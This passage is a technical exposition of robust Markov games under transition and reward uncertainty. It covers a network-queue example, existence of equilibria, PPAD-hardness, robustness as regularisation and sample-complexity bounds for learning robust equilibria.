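The example is one node of a computer network. Packets, which are blocks of data, wait in a buffer until a server processes them. A router controls how fast packets enter, and a service provider controls how fast the server works. The state is the number of packets in the system, from 0 to 30. At each step, the router chooses to admit a packet every 10 or every 25 seconds on average, and the provider aims to serve one every 11 or every 20 seconds. With an admission rate λ and a service rate μ, both in packets per second, the queue shrinks by one packet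 with probability μ/(λ + μ) and otherwise grows by one. (An empty queue always grows and a full one always shrinks.)

The two players pay only each other, so the game is zero-sum. The router pays the provider 110 for fast service or 90 for slow service, plus a holding cost that rises from 1.4 with one packet in the system to 56 with thirty. The provider pays the router 60 if both choose their fast rate, 70 if both choose their slow rate, and 20 or 30 if the speeds don't match. Because of the holding cost, the provider gains from a long queue and the router from a short one.

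The uncertainty is in the service rate. Kardeş and colleagues solve five versions, in which the average service time may differ from the intended one by up to 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds in either direction. In the widest version, "fast" service can take from 2 to 20 seconds on average. If both players choose their fast rates, the queue shrinks with probability 0.48 in the nominal model, but the true probability can be from 0.33 to 0.83. The provider earns less when the queue empties, so it plans for 0.83, while the router plans for 0.33 and admits packets more slowly as the range of possible service times widens.

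The table gives the players' robust values for a game that starts with an empty queue and has a discount factor of 0.95.

| Service time may differ by up to | Provider's worst case (receives) | Router's worst case (pays) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 1,185.3 | 1,192.2 |
| 3 seconds | 1,179.8 | 1,200.6 |
| 5 seconds | 1,175.4 | 1,210.5 |
| 7 seconds | 1,171.9 | 1,221.4 |
| 9 seconds | 1,168.8 | 1,232.9 |

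The two columns would be equal in an ordinary zero-sum game, and they are equal here for any single kernel, because the provider receives whatever the router pays. But the provider's robust value is the lowest payment over the uncertainty set, while the router's is the highest. The two robust payoffs therefore add up to the lowest payment minus the highest, which is −64.1 in the widest version.

The game is defined as zero-sum, but the players have to treat it as general-sum. All equilibria of a discounted zero-sum game have the same value, whereas its robust version may have equilibria with different values and is harder to solve. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2026) traces the problem to the order of the maxima and minima. Player 1's guarantee involves a minimum over kernels, and the limit that player 2 can enforce involves a maximum over them.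 These two values generally differ, so the classical zero-sum argument that they are equal no longer works.

### What the simulation measures

Kardeş and colleagues motivate the robust approach by solving the ordinary game repeatedly with service rates sampled from the intervals. The provider's equilibrium strategy differs markedly from one sample to the next. This variation alone doesn't show that anyone loses much by using the wrong strategy, since the fisher's strategy also switched abruptly without harm to the fisher.

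They then simulated 300 runs of each version, with both players using either their ordinary equilibrium strategies or their robust ones. The program drew new service rates from the intervals at every step.

| Service time may differ by up to | Mean payoff, ordinary | Mean payoff, robust | Standard deviation, ordinary | Standard deviation, robust | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
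| 1 second | 1,194 | 1,192 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 1.9% |
| 3 seconds | 1,196 | 1,196 | 21.0 | 20.5 | 2.6% |
| 5 seconds | 1,194 | 1,193 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 10.6% |
| 7 seconds | 1,194 | 1,193 | 17.9 | 15.5 | 13.7% |
| 9 seconds | 1,192 | 1,192 | 17.8 | 16.8 | 5.8% |

Kardeş and colleagues count the lower standard deviations as a benefit to both players. They give no error bars, but 300 runs determine a standard deviation only to within about 4%, so the difference between two of them is uncertain by about 6%. Only the 13.7% reduction is more than twice that uncertainty. Still, all five comparisons show a reduction, averaging about 7%, so there is probably a small effect.

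This effect probably has little to do with robustness. The program redraws the service rates at every step, so only the average transition probabilities matter. All runs of one version with the same strategies therefore effectively take place in a single environment, well inside the uncertainty set. The standard deviation measures random variation in arrivals and completed services, not how much the payoff depends on errors in the simulator. The robust strategies also maximise a worst-case average, which is a different goal from reducing variation.

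The single environment differs from the nominal model because the draws are uniform in packets per second, which favours short service times. In the widest version, when both players choose their fast rates, the queue shrinks with probability 0.69 on average instead of 0.48. This could hardly change the mean payoff, because service speed affects the payments only through the length of the queue. The holding cost is just 4.3 with ten packets in the system, while the average payment is about 60 per step. Each run also starts with an empty queue, and steps after the fiftieth carry only 8% of the total weight. Any change in the mean would help one player at the other's expense, so it could not show a benefit to both.

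The simulation shows that both players can switch to robust strategies without either doing noticeably worse under average conditions. It doesn't measure how well these strategies protect them under bad conditions. One could test that by holding the service rate at one end of its interval for a whole run and comparing how the player who fears that end does with and without the robust strategy. Kardeş and colleagues warn that robust players can be overly conservative, and they leave to future research the question of when a robust formulation is preferable.

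### Can both players be right?

Roch and Wang describe the model as having a "player-specific environment" for each agent instead of one adversary that all agents face. The provider and the router can therefore plan for opposite errors in the server's speed, though at most one of them can be planning for the right environment, because they share one server and it can't be both faster and slower than intended.

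The uncertainty set describes how much error each player wants to be prepared for, rather than forecasting what will happen. A farmer on a hill may insure against drought and a neighbour in the valley against flood, even though both are unlikely to happen in the same summer. In the widest version of the queue, if both players use their equilibrium strategies and the service rates stay within their intervals, the expected payment lies between 1,168.8 and 1,232.9. The provider relies only on the lower limit and the router only on the upper one, so both guarantees hold at once.

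The robust equilibrium is also an approximate equilibrium in every environment in the set. If a player deviates, the new policy's worst case is no better than that of the equilibrium policy. Whichever environment is the true one, the player can therefore gain at most the amount by which the new policy's value varies over the set. This amount shrinks with the set. *Robust games* (Radi, 2017) extends the model of Aghassi and Bertsimas to a broader class of payoff functions and presents the robust approach as a reason for rational players to settle on an approximate equilibrium.

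I think this answers the objection for each player's own decision. But it also means that nobody should read robust values as predictions or add them up. A network designer who added the two values in the widest version would conclude that the players lose 64.1 between them, even though one player's loss is always the other's gain.

The alternative is a single nature that picks one kernel for all agents, but it needs a goal. If all agents have the same reward, the obvious goal is to minimise it. *Robust optimal policies for team Markov games* (2021) does this, and every policy that is optimal for the team in its worst case is then also a robust Markov perfect equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, nature has to favour one player. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) uses a single uncertainty set and a single payoff, which player 1 maximises and player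 2 minimises. If nature lowers that payoff, it helps player 2, and only player 1 gets a guarantee. When interests are mixed, nature has no obvious goal, and Roch and Wang leave shared worst-case kernels to future research.

A shared nature can even remove the equilibrium, as an example from Roch and Wang's paper shows. Two players each choose left or right. If their choices differ, player 1 gets nothing. If they match, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 with a probability that depends on the environment. In environment A, that probability is 1 if both choose left and 0.5 if both choose right. In environment B, the two values are swapped.

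Suppose a single nature works against player 1, and player 1 tosses a coin. If player 2 always goes left, they match half the time, nature picks B, and player 1 expects 0.25. If player 2 also tosses a coin, nature can spoil only one of the two kinds of match, and player 1 expects 0.375. Player 2 therefore wants to be predictable, so that nature can spoil the match that will occur. But if player 2 always goes left, player 1 will go left too and expect 0.5, and player 2 will then switch to the right. Player 1 can guarantee at most 0.25, while player 2 cannot hold player 1 below 1/3. These two values would have to be equal in an equilibrium, so none exists.

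Suppose player 2 instead has a separate nature, which picks the environment that maximizes player 2's loss. Against a coin-tossing player 1, player 2's worst-case loss is 0.5 from always going left but only 0.375 from tossing a coin. Both players tossing a coin is an equilibrium. The difference lies in the second condition of Kakutani's theorem. Mixing two good strategies never hurts a player when nature maximizes that player's loss, but it can when nature minimizes it. The existence proof depends on the separate natures, even though they look inconsistent.

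The shared nature causes this trouble only because it must choose either A or B for all joint actions at once. If it could choose separately for each joint action, it would spoil both kinds of match. Every joint action would then have its worst-case payoff, giving an ordinary zero-sum game, which has an equilibrium.

Roch and Wang use the example to prove that a robust game with long-run average rewards may have no stationary equilibrium. Their proof gives player 2 the negative of player 1's worst case, which amounts to one shared nature. Under their definition, however, each player has its own worst case, and the two coin tosses are an equilibrium. The claim is still correct, because ordinary games are robust games with a radius of zero, and some ordinary games have no stationary equilibrium under average rewards.

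### Fixed horizons and long-run averages

The existence theorem of Kardeş and colleagues applies to discounted games. For games with a fixed number of steps, *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) constructs a robust Nash equilibrium by working back from the last step. At that step, each state is a one-shot game with a Nash equilibrium, and the equilibrium payoffs become the state's values. At the step before, each player's reward plus the robust backup gives that player's payoff for every joint action. These payoffs define another one-shot game, and the process repeats back to the first step.

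The construction only requires that nature choose separately for each state and joint action. It works for total variation distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or any other measure of distance, and the number of states may be infinite. In *Roping in Uncertainty*, McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024) generalise the theorem to uncertainty sets that depend on the players' policies. Even in these games, computing an equilibrium is much harder than proving that one exists.

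Without a last step or a discount factor, neither argument works. Some systems, such as communication networks, run indefinitely and are judged by their average reward per step. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* gives the Big Match as the canonical example of a game in which stationary policies are not good enough in the long run. Each day, player 2 picks 0 or 1 and player 1 guesses which. A correct guess earns player 1 a point. If player 1 ever guesses 1, that day's result repeats forever.

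Suppose player 1 guesses 1 with the same probability every day. If that probability is zero, player 2 always picks 1 and player 1 never scores. If it is positive, player 2 always picks 0, so player 1 eventually guesses 1, is wrong, and gets nothing from then on. So no stationary policy guarantees player 1 an average above 0, although a policy that remembers past days can guarantee almost 0.5.

Roch and Wang exclude such games with a condition on the dynamics. In the simpler case, the game is irreducible, which means that under every stationary joint policy and every kernel in the uncertainty set, play can get from any state to any other. No mistake is then permanent, and the long-run average doesn't depend on the starting state. With the other players' policies fixed, the robust Bellman equation for one agent becomes

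g + V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

Here g is the average reward per step, and V(s) measures how good it is to start in state s compared with other states. The contraction argument fails because there is no factor γ to shrink errors. Roch and Wang prove that the solution is unique up to adding the same constant to every V(s). This was unsettled even for a single agent, and they report that an earlier published proof that a solution exists was incorrect. Using this result, and assuming the uncertainty set is closed, bounded and convex, they apply Kakutani's theorem again to obtain a stationary robust Nash equilibrium.

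They also prove existence for weakly communicating games. In these games, some states may be temporary, so that play eventually leaves them for good under every joint policy. Among the remaining states, each player must have some policy that can lead from any state to any other, whatever the kernel and the other players' policies. Roch and Wang also assume that the Bellman equation for a player's best response has only one solution, up to a constant. The equation no longer identifies all best responses, so they apply Kakutani's theorem to the set of those it does identify.

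The queue is irreducible in all five versions, because under every permitted service rate it has some chance of growing and some chance of shrinking. A total variation set with a radius of 0.31 would violate this condition, because with slow admission and fast service the queue grows with probability 0.306 in the nominal model, and nature could reduce this to zero. Allowing for more error in the simulator can therefore make the theorem inapplicable even when the nominal game satisfies its condition. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The fishing game meets neither, since the count of punishments never falls, but it still has a stationary equilibrium because the payoffs are the same in every state.

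Roch and Wang also show that, for irreducible games, any limit of discounted robust equilibria as the discount factor γ approaches 1 is a robust equilibrium for the average reward. One can therefore approximate an average-reward equilibrium by solving a discounted game with γ close to 1.

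## Why uncertainty makes two-player games hard to solve

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a robust equilibrium exists, but gives no method for finding one. Efficient methods exist for two simpler problems: robust planning for one agent with rectangular uncertainty, and zero-sum games for two players who know the environment exactly. McMahan, Artiglio and Xie prove in *Roping in Uncertainty* that the combined problem is PPAD-hard, which makes a fast general algorithm unlikely. Their result holds even for a zero-sum game with a single round and uncertain rewards, and for a two-step zero-sum game in which only the transitions are uncertain.

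### Two problems with fast solutions

In a one-round zero-sum game, player 1 looks for the action probabilities that maximise the lowest expected payoff across player 2's actions. This is a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and fast algorithms for solving these have existed for decades. A game with a fixed number of steps can be solved by working back from the last step, with one linear programme for each state at each step.

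Robust planning for one agent is also a zero-sum game, with nature as the opponent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) pairs robust control with the maximin value of a game, the most that a player can guarantee. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explain that if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, convex, closed and bounded, the agent's best guarantee is the same whether the agent or nature commits first, and the robust Bellman equation identifies an optimal policy.

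*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) also fills the gap that Iyengar left in the linear programming method. It constructs a single linear programme that gives the exact robust value and all optimal stationary policies. The programme requires an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set described by linear constraints, such as a total variation set, and its size stays polynomial when the discount factor is fixed. No such programme can work for s-rectangular sets in general, because a problem whose data are all rational can have an irrational optimal value.

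Even with one agent, the shape of the uncertainty set affects how hard the problem is to solve exactly. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) gives fast exact algorithms for sets that limit the sum of the errors (L1) or the largest error (L∞), but proves hardness results for norms in between. These results concern exact solutions, which robust value iteration can still approximate.

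### What PPAD-hard means

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Its standard example, End of a Line, is a puzzle about points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. We know one point where a line starts, so that line must end somewhere, and the task is to find an end or another start. A short program computes the neighbours of any point, but if the points have n-bit labels, there can be 2ⁿ of them. Following the line could therefore take exponentially long, and nobody knows a method that is always fast.

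A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in a one-round game with two players whose interests are partly opposed and partly aligned. PPAD-hardness differs from NP-hardness, where the question is often whether a solution exists at all.

The problem remains hard even when an approximate equilibrium is enough. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) states that if End of a Line takes exponential time, then for some fixed error, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions per player can take roughly n to the power log n steps. This grows faster than any polynomial, though much more slowly than 2ⁿ. Like PPAD-hardness, this result applies to the worst games of a given size, and many particular games are easy.

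### Hiding any two-player game in a zero-sum one

The hardness proof turns any two-player game into a zero-sum game with uncertain rewards. Let A(a, b) and B(a, b) be the two players' payoffs in the original game when player 1 chooses a and player 2 chooses b. Subtracting a large enough constant from all the payoffs ensures that A + B is never positive, without changing either player's incentives.

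In the corresponding robust zero-sum game, player 2 pays player 1 an uncertain amount, which can be anything from A(a, b) to −B(a, b) for each joint action (a, b). Player 1 plans for the lowest payment and expects A(a, b). Player 2 plans for the highest and expects to lose −B(a, b), which is a payoff of B(a, b). Each player's worst-case payoff therefore equals its payoff in the original game, so the robust equilibria are the original game's Nash equilibria. The approximate equilibria are also the same. A fast algorithm for the robust zero-sum game would therefore solve every two-player game.

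Take the two drivers at the crossroads, who get 1 for going alone, 0 for waiting and −10 each for a crash. Subtracting 0.5 from every payoff gives these payments from driver 2 to driver 1:

| | Driver 2 goes | Driver 2 waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver 1 goes | −10.5 to 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Driver 1 waits | −0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

If both drivers assume the midpoints are correct, each does better by going, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is that both go and neither loses anything. Worst-case planning restores the three equilibria of the crossroads game: driver 1 goes and driver 2 waits, the reverse, or each goes with probability 1/11. The drivers' worst-case payoffs in these equilibria are (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), respectively.

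The difficulty arises because each player considers a separate worst case. The two players' expectations for a joint action differ by the width of its interval, and both would like to avoid joint actions with wide intervals. Although they are opponents, their caution therefore leaves them with a common interest and a coordination problem. The strictest form of rectangularity does not help, because the intervals are already independent of one another.

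The problem does not arise when a single nature opposes only player 1, as in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*. The payment is then A(a, b) for both players, so a linear programme solves the game.

### Uncertain transitions are enough

The same construction works when both players know all the rewards. In the first step, player 2 pays player 1 the known amount (A(a, b) − B(a, b))/2. The game then moves to one of two final states. In one, player 2 pays a large amount M, and in the other nothing, whatever the players do there. Under the nominal kernel each final state has probability 1/2, but the true probability of the expensive one may differ from that by up to

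δ(a, b) = −(A(a, b) + B(a, b)) / (2M)

Player 1 plans for 1/2 − δ and expects A(a, b) + M/2 in total. Player 2 plans for 1/2 + δ and expects B(a, b) − M/2. The constants don't affect anyone's choices, so the original game is back again. (The printed proof in *Roping in Uncertainty* lets the second payment depend on the actions taken in the second step, which breaks the argument. Fixing the payments at 0 and M repairs it.)

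This version needs a different margin of error for each joint action, so a modeller who uses one radius σ everywhere might hope to escape. With total variation sets, that hope fails. For player 1, nature moves σ of probability from the best state the joint action can reach to the worst state anywhere. For player 2, it does the opposite. If each reachable state has a probability of at least σ, the two losses add up to

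σ × (gap between the best and worst states anywhere + gap between the best and worst reachable states)

Only the second gap varies with the joint action. Both players therefore dislike joint actions with widely spread outcomes, and a designer can set the spread to reproduce any A + B. Each joint action needs two final states, worth M/2 + d and M/2 − d, each reached half the time, where d = −(A + B)/(2σ). The game also needs two final states, worth 0 and M, that only nature uses. The hardness therefore extends to the robust Markov games of Shi and colleagues, for any fixed radius up to 1/2.

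Some uncertainty sets leave the game zero-sum. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the contamination model from robust statistics, in which the game can move to any state with probability σ instead of following its usual transitions. In the worst case, player 1 loses σ times the gap between the average value of the next state and the lowest value, and player 2 loses σ times the gap between the highest value and the average. These losses add up to σ times the gap between the highest and lowest values, whatever actions the players choose. The players' worst-case payoffs therefore add up to a constant, and the game can be solved by working back from the last step with a linear programme in each state.

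### Uncertainty as a penalty on policies

To see which sets are harmless, it helps to write the worst case as a penalty. Let x and y be the two players' action probabilities in a one-round game, and let L(a, b) be the amount by which the simulator overstates player i's payoff for a joint action. The uncertainty set contains all the tables L that player i wants to be prepared for. Its worst-case payoff is the nominal payoff minus

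Ωᵢ(x, y) = max over L of Σ x(a) y(b) L(a, b)

Ωᵢ is the support function of the set, which measures how far the set extends in a given direction. Here the direction is the table of joint probabilities x(a)y(b).

A robust equilibrium is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player incurs this penalty, which machine learning researchers call a regulariser. McMahan and colleagues prove the equivalence for Markov games with s-rectangular uncertainty, where nature chooses separately in each state, so each state can have its own penalty. They extend *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021), which showed that a single-agent decision process with a penalty on the policy is a robust decision process with uncertain rewards. With one agent, the penalty depends only on that agent's policy, and robust planning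 can be as fast as planning with an ordinary regulariser, but with two players the penalty can depend on both policies.

Consider a game in which player 1 receives 3 from player 2 if both choose left, 1 if both choose right, and nothing otherwise. Without uncertainty, each player chooses left with probability 0.25, and player 1's expected payoff is 0.75. The table compares three ways of allowing for errors of size α = 0.4. It shows player 1's penalty, and player 2's is the mirror image.

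| Errors allowed | Penalty | Player 1 chooses left | Player 2 chooses left | Worst-case payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75, −0.75 |
| Up to α in every entry | α | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35, −1.15 |
| Whole table within a Euclidean ball of radius α | α‖x‖₂‖y‖₂ | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.49, −0.99 |
| Errors adding up to α for each action of the opponent | α · max x(a) | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.45, −1.05 |

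If every entry in the payoff matrices may be off by up to α, the worst case is that they are all lower by α. The probabilities of the joint actions add up to 1, so this reduces each player's expected payoff by α whatever the players do, and it doesn't change how they play.

A Euclidean ball instead limits the square root of the sum of squared errors over the whole table. Nature concentrates the error on the most likely joint actions, and each player's penalty is α‖x‖₂‖y‖₂, which is α times the product of the policies' Euclidean norms. A player's norm is 1 if it always takes the same action and 1/√2 if it tosses a coin between two. Each player therefore loses α if both always take the same action, but α/2 if both toss coins. The worst-case payoffs add up to −2α‖x‖₂‖y‖₂. This sum depends on the players' policies, so the game is general-sum.

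Player 2 mixes less than before, even though both penalties favour mixing. In an equilibrium where player 1 uses both actions, player 2's probabilities must give player 1 no reason to shift towards either one. Player 1's penalty gives it a new reason to choose left more often, and player 2 offsets this by making left less profitable.

The product rules out the usual linear programme but does not prove that Euclidean balls are hard. The equilibrium in this small example is still unique. The hardness theorem covers uncertainty sets in general, so it does not establish how hard a particular family is.

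### When the penalty splits

*Roping in Uncertainty* identifies a class of sets that avoids this coupling, which it calls efficiently player-decomposable. Each player's penalty must be a sum of one part that depends only on x and another that depends only on y, and both parts must be easy to compute. Player 1 has no control over y, so the part of its penalty that depends on y cannot affect its choice. We can delete that part, do the same for player 2, and then credit each player with the other's remaining penalty, which is equally harmless. If f(x) and g(y) are the parts that remain, player 1 maximises and player 2 minimises

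Σ x(a) y(b) R(a, b) − f(x) + g(y)

where R is the nominal payment. This is a zero-sum game with a convex penalty for each player, and standard convex optimisation solves it.

The class includes L1 and L∞ sets that give the player a separate error budget for each opponent action. In the L1 version, the errors for one opponent action add up to at most α. Nature puts all of this error on the player's most likely action, so the penalty is α · max x(a), as in the last row of the table. In the L∞ version, every entry may be off by α, and the penalty is constant. If one L1 budget covered all entries together, nature would put all of the error on the most likely joint action, and the penalty would be α · max x(a) · max y(b), again a product. The theorem as printed uses a norm that also gives a product, but the separate budgets follow from the paper's supporting lemma.

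McMahan and colleagues also state the result for Markov games, but when a game has several steps, splitting the penalty in each state is not enough. Suppose the first step leads either to a state where the players know all payoffs or to an uncertain state where every payoff may be off by 1. The penalty is constant within each state, so it splits trivially. But each player's worst-case payoff is 1 lower in the uncertain state, so both want to avoid it. If the chance of reaching that state depends on the joint action, the first step is general-sum and can reproduce any two-player game, just as the uncertain payments did. The method still works when the two players' penalties add up to the same amount in every state, for instance when every payoff in every state may be off by the same α.

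### What an entropy bonus protects against

Many reinforcement learning algorithms add an entropy bonus to the reward, which encourages the agent to act randomly. The bonus is τ · H(x), where H(x) = −Σ x(a) log x(a), x(a) is the probability of taking action a, and τ is a weight that the designer chooses. The bonus is usually meant to encourage exploration and stabilise learning. *Roping in Uncertainty* uses entropy as an example of how the equivalence also works in reverse, giving robustness guarantees for policies that were not designed to be robust.

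Up to a constant, the bonus equals the penalty for a set of reward errors L, where L is the amount by which the simulator overstates a payoff. For each action of the opponent, the average of exp(L/τ) over the player's own n actions must be at most 1. With two actions and τ = 1, the simulator may overstate the payoff of one action by 0.5 only if it understates the other by at least 1.05. The bonus therefore protects against mistakes in comparing actions, but not against a state in which every action has a lower payoff than the simulator predicts. This doesn't matter in a one-round game, where a uniform loss changes no decision, but in a longer game the player could have avoided that state.

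The protection is also small at the weights people use. Each overstatement is at most τ · log n, where τ is the weight and n is the number of actions. For a typical weight of 0.01 and two actions, that is about 0.007 units of reward.

The connection is looser for transitions. How much a transition error lowers the player's return depends on how much the next states differ in value, so the penalty must contain the player's value function. Derman and colleagues found this for one agent, and the longer version of their paper, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), defines the regulariser over both policies and values. An entropy bonus with a fixed weight ignores values, so it doesn't match any fixed set of transition errors. The 0.007 units of reward would cover a 0.7% shift in probability between two states whose values differ by 1, but only a 0.07% shift if they differ by 10.

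The equivalence still holds for uncertain transitions if one computes the penalty from each player's values. For games with a fixed horizon, one can then work back from the last step, as in the existence proof, and solve a penalised game in each state. This turns the robust problem into a series of ordinary games, but these are usually general-sum, so solving each one may be PPAD-hard.

### Solving the games anyway

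Solvers exist despite the worst-case hardness. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, developed algorithms for zero-sum and general-sum games with uncertain transition probabilities and added them to PRISM-games, a program that checks whether a system meets its specification. They report that the implementation can handle a selection of large benchmarks. In general-sum games, the algorithms search for the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

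Some researchers change what counts as a solution. One option is to require a joint policy that is an equilibrium under every kernel in the set, rather than one in which no player can improve its own worst case by changing its policy alone. This is stricter, and *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) notes that such an equilibrium may not exist even when the true game has an ordinary one. Its learning algorithm therefore has to find equilibria and detect when none exist.

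*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) guards against unexpected behaviour by the other players rather than errors in the environment. The problem of computing its equilibria is in PPAD, so it is no harder than computing Nash equilibria. The same is true of robust one-round games in which each payoff has its own interval, because replacing each payoff with its worst case gives an ordinary two-player game.

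Looking for a weaker kind of equilibrium makes a larger difference. In the uncertain crossroads game, a traffic light that lets each driver go half the time is still a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), with a worst-case payoff of 0 for each driver, and a linear programme can find it. But *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that in discounted games, which have no last step, it is PPAD-hard to find a CCE that depends only on the current state and holds from every starting state. This is true even without uncertainty, with two players, two actions per state and only one player influencing the transitions.

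## Learning a robust equilibrium from samples

The methods in the previous section start from a known nominal kernel. In practice, agents have to estimate it, and how well they can depends on the source of their data. They may be able to query a simulator at any state and joint action, play only from a fixed starting state, or use only records of past play.

Most of this work is on learning coarse correlated equilibria in games with a fixed number of steps. The hardness result for discounted games does not apply here, because policies may depend on the step as well as the state, and an algorithm can work backward from the last step.

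### Robust coarse correlated equilibria

Suppose that a game lasts H steps, that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and that agent i has an uncertainty set of radius σᵢ. Let Vᵢ(s; π) be agent i's worst-case expected total reward when play starts in state s and the agents follow the joint policy π, which may coordinate their actions. Shi and colleagues call π a robust CCE if, for every agent i and every starting state s,

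Vᵢ(s; π) ≥ max over πᵢ′ of Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

The right-hand side is the most that agent i can guarantee by ignoring the mediator while the others keep obeying. The worst-case kernel may differ between the two sides, so an agent compares the worst case of obeying with the worst case of its best alternative. In an ε-robust CCE, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. Every robust Nash equilibrium is also a robust CCE, so a robust CCE always exists in these games.

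In the uncertain crossroads game, for example, a driver who obeys the traffic light has a worst-case payoff of 0. If the other driver obeys the light, always going has a worst-case payoff of −5 and always waiting has one of −0.5, so neither driver gains by ignoring the light.

### Distributionally robust Nash value iteration

Shi and colleagues assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and joint action. Their algorithm, distributionally robust Nash value iteration (DR-NVI), draws the same number of next states from the simulator for each state, joint action and step, and uses the frequency of each next state to estimate the nominal kernel. With this estimate, it works back from the last step, as in the existence proof for games with a fixed horizon. In each state, it adds the immediate rewards to the robust backups to get the payoffs of a one-round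 game, and uses that game's equilibrium payoffs as the state's values. Each backup takes little computation because it uses the search over a single ceiling α from the first section.

Together, the one-round equilibria form an equilibrium of the whole game. If no agent can gain by deviating from step h + 1 onwards, such a deviation cannot raise the robust backup at step h. Since the agents play an equilibrium of the one-round game at step h, none can gain by deviating there either.

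The one-round equilibria can be Nash equilibria or CCEs. Both require the same amount of data, but CCEs are easier to compute. A linear programme can find a CCE, but it has one unknown for each joint action, so it is efficient only relative to the number of joint actions.

More samples from the simulator bring the estimated kernel closer to the nominal one, but they do not shrink σ, which describes how far the real environment may be from the simulator. Iyengar's radius did shrink as data accumulated, because it measured statistical error.

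### How many samples are enough

Up to constants and logarithms, DR-NVI finds an ε-robust equilibrium with high probability from a total of

S · H³ · (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ) · min(H, 1/min σᵢ) / ε²

samples, where S is the number of states and Aᵢ the number of actions available to agent i. S and the product of the Aᵢ appear because the algorithm estimates a separate distribution for every state and joint action. The factor 1/ε² is the usual statistical cost of precision: halving the error takes four times as much data. The powers of H arise because the transition probabilities may change from step to step and because errors at different steps add up. The minimum reflects how far apart the values of two states can be.

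Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound, in which the largest Aᵢ replaces the product. With fewer samples than this bound, any algorithm has at least a one in eight chance of missing the target in some game. If only one agent has a choice of actions, the product equals the largest Aᵢ, so the two bounds agree. DR-NVI is therefore optimal, up to constants and logarithms, for single-agent robust decision processes with a fixed horizon. Shi and colleagues report that nobody had established the optimal rate for that case before.

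The bounds differ widely when there are several active agents. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, which makes the upper bound 10,000 times the lower one. With 100 states, 20 steps, σ = 0.1 for every agent and ε = 1, the upper bound is 800 billion samples and the lower bound is 80 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Trying every joint action once in each state at each step would take 200 million samples. A sixth agent with ten actions would multiply the upper bound by ten and leave the lower bound unchanged.

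This exponential growth is called the curse of multiagency. Ordinary value iteration for Markov games has the same growth when it samples every joint action. Its bound has a factor of H⁴ where DR-NVI's has H³ · min(H, 1/min σᵢ), so robustness does not increase the order of the data requirement, and reduces it for larger radii.

### Why a larger radius can need less data

It seems odd that agents should need less data to prepare for more environments. The explanation is that nature makes all states more alike. From any state, it can send the agents to the worst state with probability σ. If G is the largest possible gap between the values of two states at the next step, the gap at the current step is at most 1 + (1 − σ)G: one unit for the immediate reward, plus whatever nature leaves of the later gap. Over H steps, this adds up to

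(1 − (1 − σ)^H) / σ

which is never more than H or 1/σ. This is also the value of the leaky state in Lobel and Parr's example, where the agent loses its income with probability σ at each step. With H = 100 and σ = 0.1, no two states differ in value by more than 10, compared with up to 100 when σ = 0. A mistake about where an action leads therefore costs less, and the bound on the number of samples falls by a factor of ten.

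The saving depends on keeping ε fixed in units of reward. If the designer instead wants an error of at most 1% of the largest possible gap, ε is 1 without uncertainty but 0.1 with σ = 0.1, and the same formula requires ten times more data rather than ten times less. Worst-case planning shrinks the differences between policies, so it becomes harder to tell a good policy from one that is slightly better in relative terms.

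The bound also depends on the smallest radius among the agents. If one agent uses σ = 0.1 and another uses 0.001, there is no saving when H = 100. Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, find the same pattern and conclude that agents should have similar attitudes to risk to minimize the data they need. But raising an agent's radius only to reduce the data needed changes the problem it is solving.

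### States that only nature visits

Access to a generative model is a strong assumption, because many simulators and all physical environments only let agents start in some state and continue from there. The agents must then explore, and they see only the states that the nominal kernel leads to, though the worst-case kernel may lead to different ones.

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove that this can make learning impossible even for one agent. Their example has three steps and two states, a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state that gives none. The agent starts in the good state and, in the training environment, always stays there. In the bad state, one action leads back to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q. The example has two versions,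 which differ only in which action has probability p.

Let p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and σ = 0.1. In the worst case, nature moves the agent from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.1 and lowers the probability of recovery by 0.1. A policy that takes the better recovery action has a worst-case total of 2.79, while one that takes the other action has 2.71. The agent never sees the bad state during training, so its data are the same in both versions. Any learning rule therefore picks the wrong action at least half the time in at least one version, where its worst-case total is on average at least 0.04 below 2.79.

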